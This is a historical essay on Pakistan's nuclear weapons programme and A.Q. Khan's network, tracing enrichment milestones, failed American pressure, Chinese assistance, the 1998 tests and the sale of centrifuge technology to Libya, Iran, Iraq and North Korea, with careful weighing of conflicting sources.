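Laufer dates Pakistan's first enrichment of uranium to 4 April 1978. Khan gave the date as 6 April in a Pakistani television interview, summarised in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009). But one of the letters to Aziz Khan calls 4 June 1978 a historic day, on which the machine gave "the right product" for the first time. The Nation interprets this as a test with another gas, although the mention of a product makes that odd. A translator may have written June instead of April, which would match Laufer's date. No outsider could check any of these dates, and at least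 two of them come from Khan, but they all indicate that the machines were working by the middle of 1978, about two years after he got his laboratory.

American analysts were still focused on the wrong route to a bomb when the CIA finished a study of Pakistan on 26 April 1978. It concentrated on plutonium and concluded that even a very crude device was "probably many years away". An earlier American estimate had called it highly unlikely that anyone could set up a secret centrifuge programme without giving some sign of it. The National Security Archive's editors suspect that tight secrecy around centrifuges gave analysts false confidence, and that analysts doubted a poor country could manage the work. There had been signs, some from 1977, but officials in Washington understood them only late in 1978.

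### Why American pressure failed

President Jimmy Carter had campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons. His administration quietly cut off development aid to Pakistan in September 1977 because of the French plutonium plant. France cancelled the sale the following summer. By the time Washington told Pakistan in October 1978 that aid could resume, Pakistan no longer needed the plant.

Four days later a State Department official, Joseph Nye, told a senator that Pakistan was trying to build centrifuges. The Symington Amendment barred American aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without accepting international inspection. The administration wanted Pakistan as a friend because the Shah of Iran was losing power and communists had seized Afghanistan in 1978, so it was slow to apply the law.

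In January 1979 the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, confronted Zia with satellite photographs of Kahuta. Zia called the information ridiculous and offered to let American experts visit any place they liked, but his foreign ministry withdrew the offer. When Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, came in March, neither Zia nor his foreign minister, Agha Shahi, would agree to stop. Shahi complained of a double standard, since Washington had never pressed India as hard. Christopher asked one of his advisers whether he would want nuclear weapons if he were president of Pakistan, and the adviser said yes but added that it would be irrational.

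On 6 April 1979, two days after Bhutto's execution, the United States announced that it had suspended aid to Pakistan. Officials expected little from the suspension. A State Department paper written two weeks earlier had rated the chances of any approach as "poor", and Hummel thought that only a guarantee of Pakistan's security against India might work. Two of his colleagues proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid, but others in the department blocked it, partly because Congress would never pay for what looked like a bribe. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, refused to sign a joint pledge with Pakistan and said that if Pakistan exploded a bomb he would act at once "to smash it".

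The European governments whose firms were supplying Kahuta did not want a confrontation. Carter's envoy, Gerard Smith, toured their capitals in November 1979. The French thought they had done enough by cancelling their contract, the British said the solution depended on India, and the West Germans and the Dutch would not commit themselves. Smith also briefed Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, who was shocked by the size of the plant but had no power over a country outside the NPT.

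Bhutto and Zia also offered a justification for the bomb that went beyond India. Writing from prison after his fall, Bhutto claimed that the Christian, Jewish, Hindu and communist worlds all had nuclear capability and that only Islamic civilisation lacked it. Zia said in 1978 that a Pakistani weapon would strengthen the Muslim world. This was an early version of the argument about breaking a monopoly. Craig notes that Bhutto had never mentioned an Islamic purpose while in office, and argues that the rhetoric let both leaders present Western pressure as hostile to Muslims in general. When Western newspapers took up the phrase "Islamic bomb" in 1979 and linked the project to Libyan money, Pakistani officials denied that it served anyone but Pakistan. American and British officials found little or no evidence of a shared Muslim weapon, though CIA analysts thought in July 1979 that Pakistan might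 one day share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq.

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for the resistance. Within weeks, Carter's officials began looking for a way around the aid ban. By April 1980, according to the CIA, Pakistani officials believed that Washington had "reconciled" itself to their bomb. Congress waived the sanctions after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, and Pakistan received military and economic aid for the rest of the decade.

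In July 1982 the Reagan administration sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia in secret that it had proof of Pakistan's nuclear purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia conceded the point in conversation. He then called the intelligence a "total fabrication" in a letter to Reagan, according to the summary of an embassy cable in the Wilson Center's *My Final Meeting with President Zia* (1982). That December Reagan told Zia in person that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or separate plutonium without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive. These limits did not cover enrichment at Kahuta, so Khan could keep making bomb material without violating them.

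In a June 1983 memorandum, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992), the State Department found "unambiguous evidence" of a Pakistani nuclear weapons programme. In July 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for trying to smuggle out parts useful in nuclear weapons. According to the History News Network's *Declassified State Department Documents Disclose Internal U.S. Government Debate*, he got off with deportation after a plea bargain.

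Congress grew restless, and the administration headed off harsher measures by supporting the Pressler Amendment. The law allowed aid to continue if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents signed that certification from 1986 to 1989, which made some of their officials uncomfortable. George H.W. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and major sanctions followed. Perkovich writes that Pakistan had a rudimentary weapon by 1987.

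The Afghan war only partly explains why American pressure failed, since it was already failing in 1979, when Washington had little reason to hold back. Pressure had worked on France because France was a democracy selling one large plant in the open, and the sale mattered less to Paris than to Islamabad. Pakistan's leaders saw the bomb as a matter of survival, and Khan told Gul that sanctions had never affected the programme. Perkovich, who has no reason to flatter Khan, also doubts that any single act could have stopped Pakistan. But the war removed whatever chance steady pressure had of slowing the programme.

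### Who made the weapon

Khan said in 2009 that his plant at Kahuta had enriched uranium to weapon grade by early 1983. He also said that he wrote to Zia on 10 December 1984 that a weapon was ready and that Pakistan could explode it at a week's notice. The 1983 date is plausible. The Nuclear Museum dates Kahuta's first highly enriched uranium to 1982, and in early 1979 American analysts had predicted that Pakistan would have enough for a test by 1983 or, more likely, 1984. Laufer dates a full bomb's worth to the mid-1980s.

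The date of Pakistan's first usable weapon is harder to establish. An American intelligence cable, in the Wilson Center's *Pakistan-China* (1985), relayed reports that Pakistan had acquired one in October 1985. Perkovich dates it two years later. Christine Fair, in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, argues that Pakistan may have been a covert nuclear power as early as 1979. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as being nuclear-armed, since a state can have the material, a design that works in the laboratory and a finished bomb at different times. NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011) warns that public sources on secret programmes conflict and that some information may be deliberately false.

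Even if Khan sent the letter to Zia, that would not show that his laboratory had designed the weapon. A bomb needs both enriched uranium and a device that sets off the chain reaction. Engineers can rehearse the device in a "cold test", which uses the explosives and electronics but produces no nuclear explosion. The PAEC ran cold tests first. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an enthusiast's site, lists Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a future president, as a witness to the PAEC's second test, along with Munir Khan and a senior general. KRL had carried out its own cold tests by March 1984, but the site describes KRL's weapon design work as secondary at best. Laufer also credits the PAEC with Pakistan's first generation of nuclear weapons.

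Khan's contribution was still large. The PAEC's plutonium route had stalled, and he supplied the fissile material, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. The Nuclear Museum calls his part in the nuclear programme's success vital, though it points out that he was never officially its head. Calling him "father of the bomb" also credits him with the rest of the work.

### Help from China

Khan denied for years that anyone had helped Pakistan. When Gul asked him about foreign support in 1999, he said there had been none, direct or indirect. Five years later, under detention, he contradicted this in an account for Pakistani intelligence. According to the Deccan Herald, the Washington Post obtained the account through the journalist Simon Henderson and published parts of it in 2009. In it, Khan claimed that, at his personal request, a Chinese minister had given Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapon-grade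 uranium, enough for two bombs. The Post traced the arrangement to a secret 1976 deal between Mao Zedong and Bhutto.

Khan wrote his account in custody, where he had good reason to show that governments had approved of nuclear trade and to put himself at the centre of the story. But American intelligence had suspected Chinese help long before he wrote. In 1979 it had no hard evidence, according to the Wilson Center's *Chinese Policy and Practices Regarding Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* (1983). When American officials asked Chinese diplomats in 1982, they refused to give a clear answer, according to papers published by George Washington University. By 1983 the State Department believed that the two countries had cooperated on making bomb material and possibly on weapon design. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) presents this finding alongside Khan's account.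 A CIA estimate from the same year as the State Department finding, quoted by Rediff (2013), described Chinese verbal consent to help in 1974, a hedged commitment in 1976, and a possible package of proven design information. Laufer writes that Khan himself acquired the plans of a bomb that China had tested in 1966.

None of this American evidence confirms the gift of 50 kilograms. If Khan told the truth, Pakistan could have had material for two weapons regardless of what his plant at Kahuta produced, and the plant's first success mattered less than he claimed. The CIA thought that Pakistan could build a bomb without China, but that Chinese designs and test data might be crucial to its confidence in an untested weapon.

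### The tests of May 1998

Pakistan held back from testing for more than a decade after Khan's letter to Zia. India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and on the 13th Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, called a meeting to choose which laboratory would carry out the tests in response. Samar Mubarakmand of the PAEC promised to be ready in ten days. Krepon, following Feroz Hassan Khan, doubts that KRL could have been ready as quickly.

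Khan objected. The next day one of his staff went to the PAEC and asked for two bombs for KRL to test, as though the government had already decided in its favour. Khan also reportedly wrote to Sharif, calling the PAEC team "carpenters and blacksmiths" and proposing a joint team led by himself. The army chief, Jehangir Karamat, gave the job to the PAEC but let Khan attend with a few colleagues. According to Mubarakmand, Khan then wanted to push the button. Mubarakmand was a rival and may have embellished the story. But a year later Khan told Gul that "we" had promised to be ready in about ten days, although in Feroz Hassan Khan's account it was the PAEC that made this promise.

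Khan recalled that Sharif waited to see whether other countries would punish India, and ordered the tests on about 21 May, when it seemed they would not. On 28 May Muhammad Arshad, a junior member of the PAEC who had done the most to design the trigger, set off the explosions under the hills of Balochistan. Another test followed on 30 May. Laufer counts six tests, though Perkovich thinks the number of devices is unclear from open sources.

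Khan received Pakistan's highest civilian honour in 1996 and again in 1999. Munir Khan, who died in 1999, received it in 2012.

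## How a buying network began to sell, 1984–1999

Khan first offered centrifuge technology abroad in 1984 and began selling it in 1987. By the time he received the first of those honours, in 1996, he had been selling it for nine years. Outsiders learned of this years later, and not in the order it happened. Iran admitted in October 2003 that some of its centrifuge equipment had come from Pakistan, and Libya disclosed its own purchases that December. Libya at first said these stemmed from a decision made in 1995. Early in 2007, members of the Khan network told IAEA inspectors about older contacts, and Libya revised its account.

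### An offer to Libya

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), a senior Libyan official met Khan in January 1984. Khan described the ways of obtaining nuclear material and what each would require, then offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought Libya lacked both the skilled people and the industry for it, and the Libyans turned the offer down. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* points out that this put their first contact with Khan about ten years earlier than they had previously admitted.

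Libya was an obvious potential buyer. Muammar Gaddafi had reportedly given Bhutto between $100 million and $500 million, along with 450 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, hoping to get weapons technology in return. According to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), Pakistan offered only to train some Libyans, and the arrangement ended when Bhutto fell from power. By 1984 Libya had also hired a foreign expert to develop centrifuges, but he left in 1992 without producing one that worked. Laufer adds that another Arab country, possibly Saudi Arabia or Syria, reportedly asked Khan for nuclear help in the early 1980s. Khan may therefore have known before he met the Libyans that other governments would pay for what he had.

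Khan says that Kahuta had enriched uranium to weapon grade by early 1983, about a year before this meeting. If so, he was offering the technology abroad before he told Zia, in December 1984, that a weapon was ready, and probably before Pakistan had enough material for one bomb. This is hard to reconcile with the most innocent account, in which Khan and his suppliers finished a national job and only then looked for other work.

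The timing does not prove that Khan had always meant to sell. A working plant was his best advertisement, so he would probably have made an offer at about this point even if the idea of exporting was recent. The timing also does not show that he had anything ready to deliver, or that anyone in Islamabad knew of the offer. The date for weapon-grade uranium comes from Khan himself, and if the Nuclear Museum's earlier date is right, the gap was closer to two years.

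The date of the meeting comes mostly from Libya's own account. The Libyans could produce few documents from the 1980s, and the IAEA judged their account of the whole programme "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency uses this phrase when it lacks the information to confirm a government's statements but has no credible evidence against them. Still, Libya had little reason to invent a meeting that made its earlier disclosures look incomplete.

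### The Dubai deal of 1987

Iran turned to the black market after its attempts to get nuclear technology elsewhere had mostly failed, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). After the 1979 revolution, Western suppliers did not fulfil nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion that Iran had already signed. In the mid-1980s Iran sought foreign help to finish its power reactor at Bushehr and tried to get research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. Both efforts failed, so Iranian officials decided to buy enrichment technology illicitly.

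Iran also approached the Pakistani government. Its president, Ali Khamenei, visited Pakistan in February 1986, and the two countries' atomic energy commissions later signed an agreement on peaceful cooperation that provided training for at least six Iranians. Zia's aides said he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians and give them nothing of substance. Khan is thought to have visited Bushehr in February 1986 and again in January 1987, and reportedly recommended centrifuges to the Iranians. It is unclear whether he or they first raised the idea of a private sale.

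On 28 February 1987 the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran wrote to the prime minister about acquiring centrifuge technology and asked for complete confidentiality. The prime minister approved on 5 March. That year Iranian officials met Khan's associates in Switzerland and then in Dubai. According to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, the sellers in Dubai were S. Mohamed Farouq, an Indian-born trader whose company had sold computers to Khan, and his Sri Lankan nephew, B.S.A. Tahir. Heinz Mebus, a German engineer and an old friend and supplier of Khan's, reportedly attended some of the meetings. These meetings are the first known case of Khan's foreign associates working for him on anything other than purchases for Pakistan.

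The network made its offer to Iran on one handwritten page. The items ranged from a single dismantled centrifuge with its drawings to plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines, at prices reportedly from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars. Iran first showed the page to inspectors on 12 January 2005, the IAEA's Pierre Goldschmidt told its board in a statement quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (2005). The American ambassador to the IAEA cited press reports that the sellers had meant the offer as the first of several phases, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*.

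The Iranians bought little of what the network offered. They say they received parts of two dismantled centrifuges and the supporting drawings, which the IAEA found consistent with purchasing records and information from members of the network. They got other items on offer directly from other suppliers. Rediff's *Complete Coverage*, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that the IAEA believed Iran had paid these suppliers, some of them Chinese and Russian, far less than Khan's middlemen wanted. The network had also given the Iranians names of suppliers. Khan's agents were selling the same two things he had taken from the Netherlands twelve years earlier, drawings and a list of companies.

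Iran also received a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and shaping the metal into hemispheres, a step towards making a weapon. Iran says the network supplied it without being asked, along with the centrifuge papers. That is possible, but the handwritten offer had included equipment for the same work, so the subject had at least been raised.

Iran says that it then put only three researchers on the project and had no contact with the network until 1993. According to Laufer, Pakistan's government contradicted this, saying that shipments of P-1 parts went to Iran from 1989 to 1991 and then stopped. Neither account is reliable. Iran told inspectors in 2003 that it had made its centrifuges itself, and dropped that claim after they confronted it with uranium traces on the machines. Pakistan's claim that shipments stopped in 1991 was false, since the IAEA later established that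 parts arrived in the mid-1990s.

### Iraq suspects a trap

In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition began to form against it. On 6 October Iraq's intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, sent the country's nuclear weapons programme a memorandum describing an offer, made in Khan's name, to help Iraq enrich uranium and build a nuclear weapon. The Wilson Center has published a translation of the memorandum.

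The man who brought the offer seems to have called himself Malik. *Project AB*, published by ISIS, the research institute that Albright founded, names him as Malik Zahid and says he claimed to work for a company owned by Khan's brother. According to Iran Watch's *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990*, he met the Iraqis at the offices of a Mukhabarat purchasing organisation. He promised designs for a bomb and said that any goods needed from Western Europe could be shipped through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The price was $5 million in advance and a ten per cent commission on everything the network bought for Iraq.

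In another document from the same year, a letter attributed to one of Khan's business associates and quoted by Rediff (2010), the writer recalled that the bomb had taken Pakistan ten years and $300 million. With Pakistan's experience and contacts, the writer claimed, Iraq could have "A.B." in about three years for about $150 million. Inspectors took the initials to mean "atomic bomb". The writer was trying to make a sale and had good reason to understate the time and cost. But the argument was sound, since Pakistan had spent much of its time finding suppliers and correcting mistakes that a later buyer need not repeat.

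Iraqi papers suggest that officials were wary of the offer but interested. The papers surfaced after Laufer wrote in 2005 that Iraq was believed to have turned it down as a trap. According to The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010), the officials asked the Pakistanis for sample drawings as proof that they could deliver. One official wrote in the margin that the Mukhabarat had given an assurance that the offer was not a sting. Another note raised the possibility that the Pakistanis were only "testing the waters". Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's nuclear programme, advised the intelligence service to explore the offer, although he too thought that Western agencies might be behind it. The matter went no further after the coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991.

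Inspectors found the first of these papers in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and directed them to a chicken farm he owned. They could not establish whether Khan had sent Malik, because everyone involved was dead or refused to talk. Laufer calls the investigation of the 1990s inconclusive, but according to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, IAEA officials were convinced that the offer was genuine and that Iraq had not asked for it. The details support the officials' view, since few outsiders in 1990 could have known that Khan's associates sold nuclear technology from Dubai with goods from Western Europe. Libya and Iran both later described dealings of this kind.

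### Libya's order goes to Iran

Khan was also talking to the Libyans again. Between late 1989 and January 1991 he met another senior official several times, and this time they reached an agreement on P-1 technology. Libya received some drawings and components that January, but no complete machine, and its government thought the information was not worth what it had paid. A committee of Libyan scientists began to study the drawings in February. In 1992 the United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya because of the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the agreement collapsed. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

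Most of these goods ended up in Iran. The Iranians say that in 1993 the network approached an Iranian company on its own initiative, and that word of the offer reached the head of the state budget organisation and then the Atomic Energy Organization. Members of the network gave a different account, and in 2007 the IAEA still could not confirm who had initiated contact. From interviews with Libyans and members of the network, it concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the items and that Iran received them between 1994 and 1996.

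This finding makes Iran's version more believable, because dealers with a warehouse full of parts and a customer under embargo had good reason to look for another buyer. But the Iranians also had a motive to make contact, because they were struggling to make centrifuges from the 1987 drawings. In *The nuclear shopping-mall*, the BBC correspondent Gordon Corera writes only that the two sides "resumed contact".

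The deal covered parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges, which Iranian merchant ships began to collect early in 1994. Many of the parts were of poor quality, and some of the old machines were reportedly damaged when the Iranians unpacked and tried to assemble them. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a set of general drawings for the P-2 as compensation. Members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA. Tahir later claimed that three complete P-2 machines had followed in 1997, but he offered no documents, and as of November 2007 the IAEA had no credible evidence that Iran had received any.

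The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) reports that the Iranians acknowledged up to ten meetings with the middlemen between 1996 and 1999, all about bad parts and technical questions. Other accounts list 13 meetings between 1994 and 1999. Both figures may be right, because the higher one covers two more years, when the parts were arriving. The Iranians had bought Khan's drawings and then his machines, but they still needed his associates to explain why the machines did not work.

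Nobody outside the deals knows exactly what Iran paid. Corera gives about $3 million for the 1987 sale, which he says the parties concluded in a Dubai hotel room, and calls the later deal larger but gives no figure. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* gives $3 million for the 1987 sale and the same amount as the first payment for the later deal. According to Laufer, Tahir told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million for parts that arrived in 1994 or 1995. Iran may have paid this sum twice, or writers may have attached one payment to both deals.

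Khan remembered a smaller sum. In December 2003, expecting arrest, he wrote his wife a letter quoted in Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012). He said that in the late 1980s he and his colleagues had sent Iran drawings and some components at a general's request, and that he "must have got money for it ($1 million)". This could have been his own share, though he did not say so. The IAEA's reports describe the goods and the meetings in detail but give no price for either deal. On any of these figures, Iran's known payments came to a few million dollars, a small fraction of what Libya later spent.

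### Old machines and excess orders

The usual explanation for the turn to exports starts with leftover equipment. In the mid-1980s KRL began to replace the P-1 with the more efficient P-2, which left Khan with machines and parts that Pakistan no longer needed. Iran's purchases fit this explanation well. Many of the documents from the 1987 deal dated from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and later shipments included parts with traces of highly enriched uranium from use in Pakistan.

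The surplus cannot easily explain the offer to Libya in January 1984, however, because Kahuta still depended on the P-1 then. Khan could sell drawings and suppliers' names repeatedly, whether or not KRL had spare parts. The surplus made exporting cheap and determined what the first customers got, but Khan seems to have had the idea before there was a surplus.

Laufer reports that in the mid-1980s Khan also began to buy twice as many components as Pakistan's programme required. Western intelligence services missed this because they assumed all his purchases were for Pakistan. It is unclear whether all the extra goods reached Pakistan or some went straight to Dubai.

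If Khan placed double orders so that he could resell half, he was running an export business by design and not merely clearing old stock. But he may have had a simpler reason to order too much. After Musharraf took power in 1999, Pakistan's National Accountability Bureau, which investigates corruption, compiled a dossier on Khan. Its investigators suspected him of taking kickbacks from suppliers and of making needlessly large purchases so that he could skim off part of the payments. He could have done this without intending to export anything, so the excess orders are weaker evidence of a plan to sell than they first appear. Either motive would have left him with surplus stock.

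### The suppliers

Most of the men who sold for Khan had first been his suppliers. *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005), a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that the export business grew out of one part of Pakistan's purchasing network of the 1970s and 1980s. The suppliers already had the companies, bank accounts and shipping routes, and they stood to lose business because KRL was learning to make what it had once bought from them. Exports paid the European members much more than Pakistan had for the same skills.

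Perkovich (2006), in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network*, drew on the American journalist Steve Coll's interviews with several of these men and concluded that greed was their main motive. But Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who allegedly worked on a later Libyan order, told Coll that he was three years from retirement and feared losing his job and part of his pension if he went to the authorities. Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had long supplied Pakistan, thought the world was safer if everybody had "a big stick" and not just a couple of people. He may have been sincere, but his argument also justified any order he could fill. Griffin has denied any wrongdoing in the later sales, and no one had charged him when *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* was written.

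There is good evidence that the suppliers met the Iranian customers, wrote the offers and arranged the shipments. But they could not have started selling without Khan. He met the Libyans himself in 1984, years before Farouq and Tahir met the Iranians, and the most valuable goods came from his laboratory.

### A laboratory nobody audited

Zia, who worried about foreign spies, gave Khan even more freedom than Bhutto had. According to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, only the president had the authority to question what Khan shipped into or out of the country. KRL's security staff reported to Khan and were there to protect him from foreign agents, not to watch him. For more than two decades nobody checked his foreign travel. During the Afghan war, so many covert arms shipments passed through Pakistan that unexplained cargo attracted little notice.

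The PAEC is a rough comparison. It also worked in secret and bought abroad, but it answered to government officials, and *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* found no allegation that it had taken part in the Libyan sales. This suggests that oversight made a difference, but Khan did not run the PAEC, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of oversight from Khan's influence.

Khan made his first offer to Libya and his first sale to Iran while Zia was in sole charge. The confusion after Zia's death in August 1988, which usually gets some of the blame for Khan's deals, therefore did not start them, though it may have helped him to continue. For the next eleven years the president, the prime minister and the army chief competed for power, and none of them had full control of the nuclear programme. Most of Khan's deals date from this period.

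Clary concludes that the Pakistani state had traded control for speed and that Khan was largely a rogue operator. Other writers think senior officers knew and approved. Either way, the lack of an audit explains how he could sell without getting caught, but not why he wanted to.

### Money, renown and Muslim solidarity

Khan became rich. The bureau's dossier listed several expensive houses and $8 million in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland, and he had also invested in a hotel in Timbuktu, Mali. He gave some of his money to causes including schools, mosques and hospitals, which added to his popularity. These gifts don't show where the money came from, though admirers could cite them as proof that he was not greedy.

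The dossier does not settle that either. If its suspicions about kickbacks were right, Khan could have made a fortune from Pakistan's own purchases without selling any centrifuges. Known payments from Iran were small, and his associates took a share of them. The offers are better evidence of a commercial motive than the bank accounts, because all of them had a price. Iraq was to pay a commission on every purchase, and Libya complained that it had paid too much.

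Khan also wanted fame. KRL paid at least twenty journalists in its publicity war with the PAEC. In 1987 KRL's scientists began to publish papers on advanced centrifuges, including information that Western governments would have kept secret. The papers advertised the laboratory to foreign agents, some of whom got in touch about doing business. But secret sales could not make Khan famous at home, so at most they won him the respect of the foreign officials who dealt with him.

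Sympathy for other Muslim countries is the motive that reflects best on Khan. Before he dealt with North Korea, every country known to have received an offer from him was mainly Muslim, and he had long resented the West's treatment of Pakistan. Some powerful Pakistanis shared these feelings. Mirza Aslam Beg, who became army chief in 1988, openly supported Iran. However, he denies having approved any transfer, and the first deal with Iran came before his appointment.

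But in 1990 Khan's agent offered a bomb to Iraq, which had fought Iran for eight years until 1988. Iran had already bought the drawings from Khan. If both sales had succeeded, he would have armed two Muslim countries against each other. He also charged his Muslim customers high prices for old equipment, much of which did not work properly. Sympathy may have made it easier for him to choose these buyers and feel good about it, but he did not treat them as allies.

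## Sales to North Korea and Libya, and the seizure of 2003

Iran paid Khan's associates a few million dollars for machines that often did not work. During the 1990s Khan also dealt with two governments that had more to offer. North Korea had missiles, which he wanted for his laboratory, and Libya had oil money and wanted a complete enrichment plant. In *Shopping for Bombs*, a talk about his book of that name, Corera (2006) describes the Libyan sale as closer to private business, but thinks that Pakistani officials had a good idea of what was going to North Korea. The evidence for the Libyan deal is much stronger, because Libya opened its stores to inspectors and gave details of its payments, while North Korea denied for years that it had any enrichment programme.

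### Missiles for centrifuges

In the early 1990s Pakistan was looking for missile technology, and KRL and the PAEC competed to supply it. According to Corera, the PAEC worked with China on a solid-fuelled missile. Khan wanted to remain the country's leading weapons scientist, with the money and prestige that position brought, so he turned to North Korea for help with a liquid-fuelled one. KRL called its missile the Ghauri and presented it as a Pakistani design. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that it was generally assumed to be a renamed North Korean Nodong.

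Western officials said Khan made up to 13 trips to North Korea in the 1990s. North Koreans visited KRL until at least 2001, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006). The Pakistani government has not denied the visits but says they concerned conventional weapons.

Accounts differ on how Pakistan paid North Korea for its missiles. Musharraf said in 2004 that it had paid for everything with money. Breivik and Toft point out that Pakistan's economy was weak, which made the missiles hard to afford, and that centrifuge technology would have been a cheap substitute for cash. Clary doubts that missiles were the aim. He argues that by 1997 Pakistan already had better ones from China, and that Khan more probably wanted North Korea's knowledge of how to separate plutonium. But the Chinese missiles belonged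 to the PAEC's programme, and if Corera is right about the rivalry between Khan and the PAEC, Khan had reason to want his own even if Pakistan did not need them.

The claim that enrichment equipment went to North Korea rests mainly on what Pakistanis said after Khan's arrest. Khan reportedly admitted in a written statement to his government that he had supplied discarded centrifuges, drawings and uranium gas. A Pakistani official involved in the investigation said that North Korea had ordered P-1 parts between 1997 and 2000, and an American intelligence source put the quantity at 2,000 machines. Musharraf conceded in his 2006 memoirs that nuclear secrets had gone to North Korea. These statements corroborate one another less than they seem to, because the investigators and Musharraf probably learned much of what they knew from Khan and his staff.

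Some of the evidence predates the confession. In 2000 American officials told Pakistan about their suspicions, and an inquiry found large sums in the personal accounts of several KRL scientists. The Pakistani government accepted that the money might have come from North Korea but insisted that the scientists had acted as individuals. In 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building an enrichment plant for weapons. The next year, the German authorities had a ship stopped in the Suez Canal that was carrying tubes for North Korea. The tubes matched the casing of a German URENCO centrifuge. A buyer with Khan's drawings would probably order such tubes, but the source of the drawings cannot be determined from the tubes alone.

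It is uncertain when the sales to North Korea began. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, dated the first small purchases to 1998, while other American reports put the start in the mid-1980s. Albright and Hinderstein thought the evidence strongly suggested that North Korea had received centrifuge parts and know-how, but they could find little about who arranged the deals or where the two sides met. The IAEA was not investigating Khan's dealings with North Korea.

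### The letter attributed to Jon Byong Ho

In July 2011 the Washington Post reported on a one-page letter to Khan, dated 15 July 1998 and supposedly from Jon Byong Ho, who ran North Korea's trade in missile and nuclear technology. The writer congratulated Khan on Pakistan's nuclear tests that May and introduced a Mr Yon, the new North Korean representative in Pakistan. He asked Khan to give Yon "the agreed documents, components, etc." to fly home on the plane that was bringing missile parts. He also referred to payments, partly in jewels, to two senior officers: Jehangir Karamat, the army chief, and Lieutenant General Zulfiqar Khan. Both have denied receiving anything.

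The main reason to doubt the letter is that A.Q. Khan gave it to Simon Henderson, the journalist who also received his account of Chinese help. The letter flattered Khan and supported his claim that generals had approved his dealings. He also had a grievance against Karamat, who had assigned the May tests to the PAEC.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011), an unnamed specialist nevertheless thought the letter was genuine, partly because the Post had worked hard to check it and partly because some of its contents hurt Khan. By 2011 Khan was claiming that foreign suppliers had acted without him, but in the letter he is in charge of the shipments. He had earlier named Pakistan's military intelligence service as his partner, but the letter's writer accuses that service of obstructing the trade and of killing the previous North Korean representative's wife in an attempt to kill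 him.

This is a good argument, since a forger working for Khan would probably have left those parts out. It is not conclusive, because Khan often changed his story, and parts that contradicted him in 2011 might have suited him earlier.

If the letter is genuine, it is strong evidence of barter, because one plane was to bring missile parts and take centrifuge goods back. The specialist suggests that Musharraf may still have been partly right, and that Pakistan bought the missiles with cash but traded technology for the factory that North Korea set up to make them. The letter is weaker evidence that money reached the generals, because Khan handled the arrangements and the North Koreans may have had only his word for it.

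### Libya orders a plant

Libya had backed out of its previous agreement with Khan because it thought the deal was poor value. It told the IAEA that it got back in touch with the network in 1995. B.S.A. Tahir, by then Khan's closest associate in Dubai, recalled that he and Khan met two Libyans in Istanbul in 1997, who asked for centrifuges. One of them, Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, led the Libyan side at later meetings in Casablanca and Dubai. Tahir's recollections come from a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), which relies heavily on him.

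In 1997 Libya received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. By October 2000 it had successfully tested only one machine. It then began to install small linked groups, but had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security.

In September 2000 the network also delivered two P-2 centrifuges. Libya then ordered 5,000 of them and later raised the order to 10,000, along with all the equipment needed to run them. Breivik and Toft, like many writers, date this contract to 1997, and Albright and Hinderstein put it in the late 1990s. The IAEA's later date is more reliable because its inspectors compared Libya's account with the equipment and with payment and shipping papers, and interviewed members of the network. They judged the account "consistent" with their findings, a stronger verdict than they gave on Libya's efforts in the 1980s.

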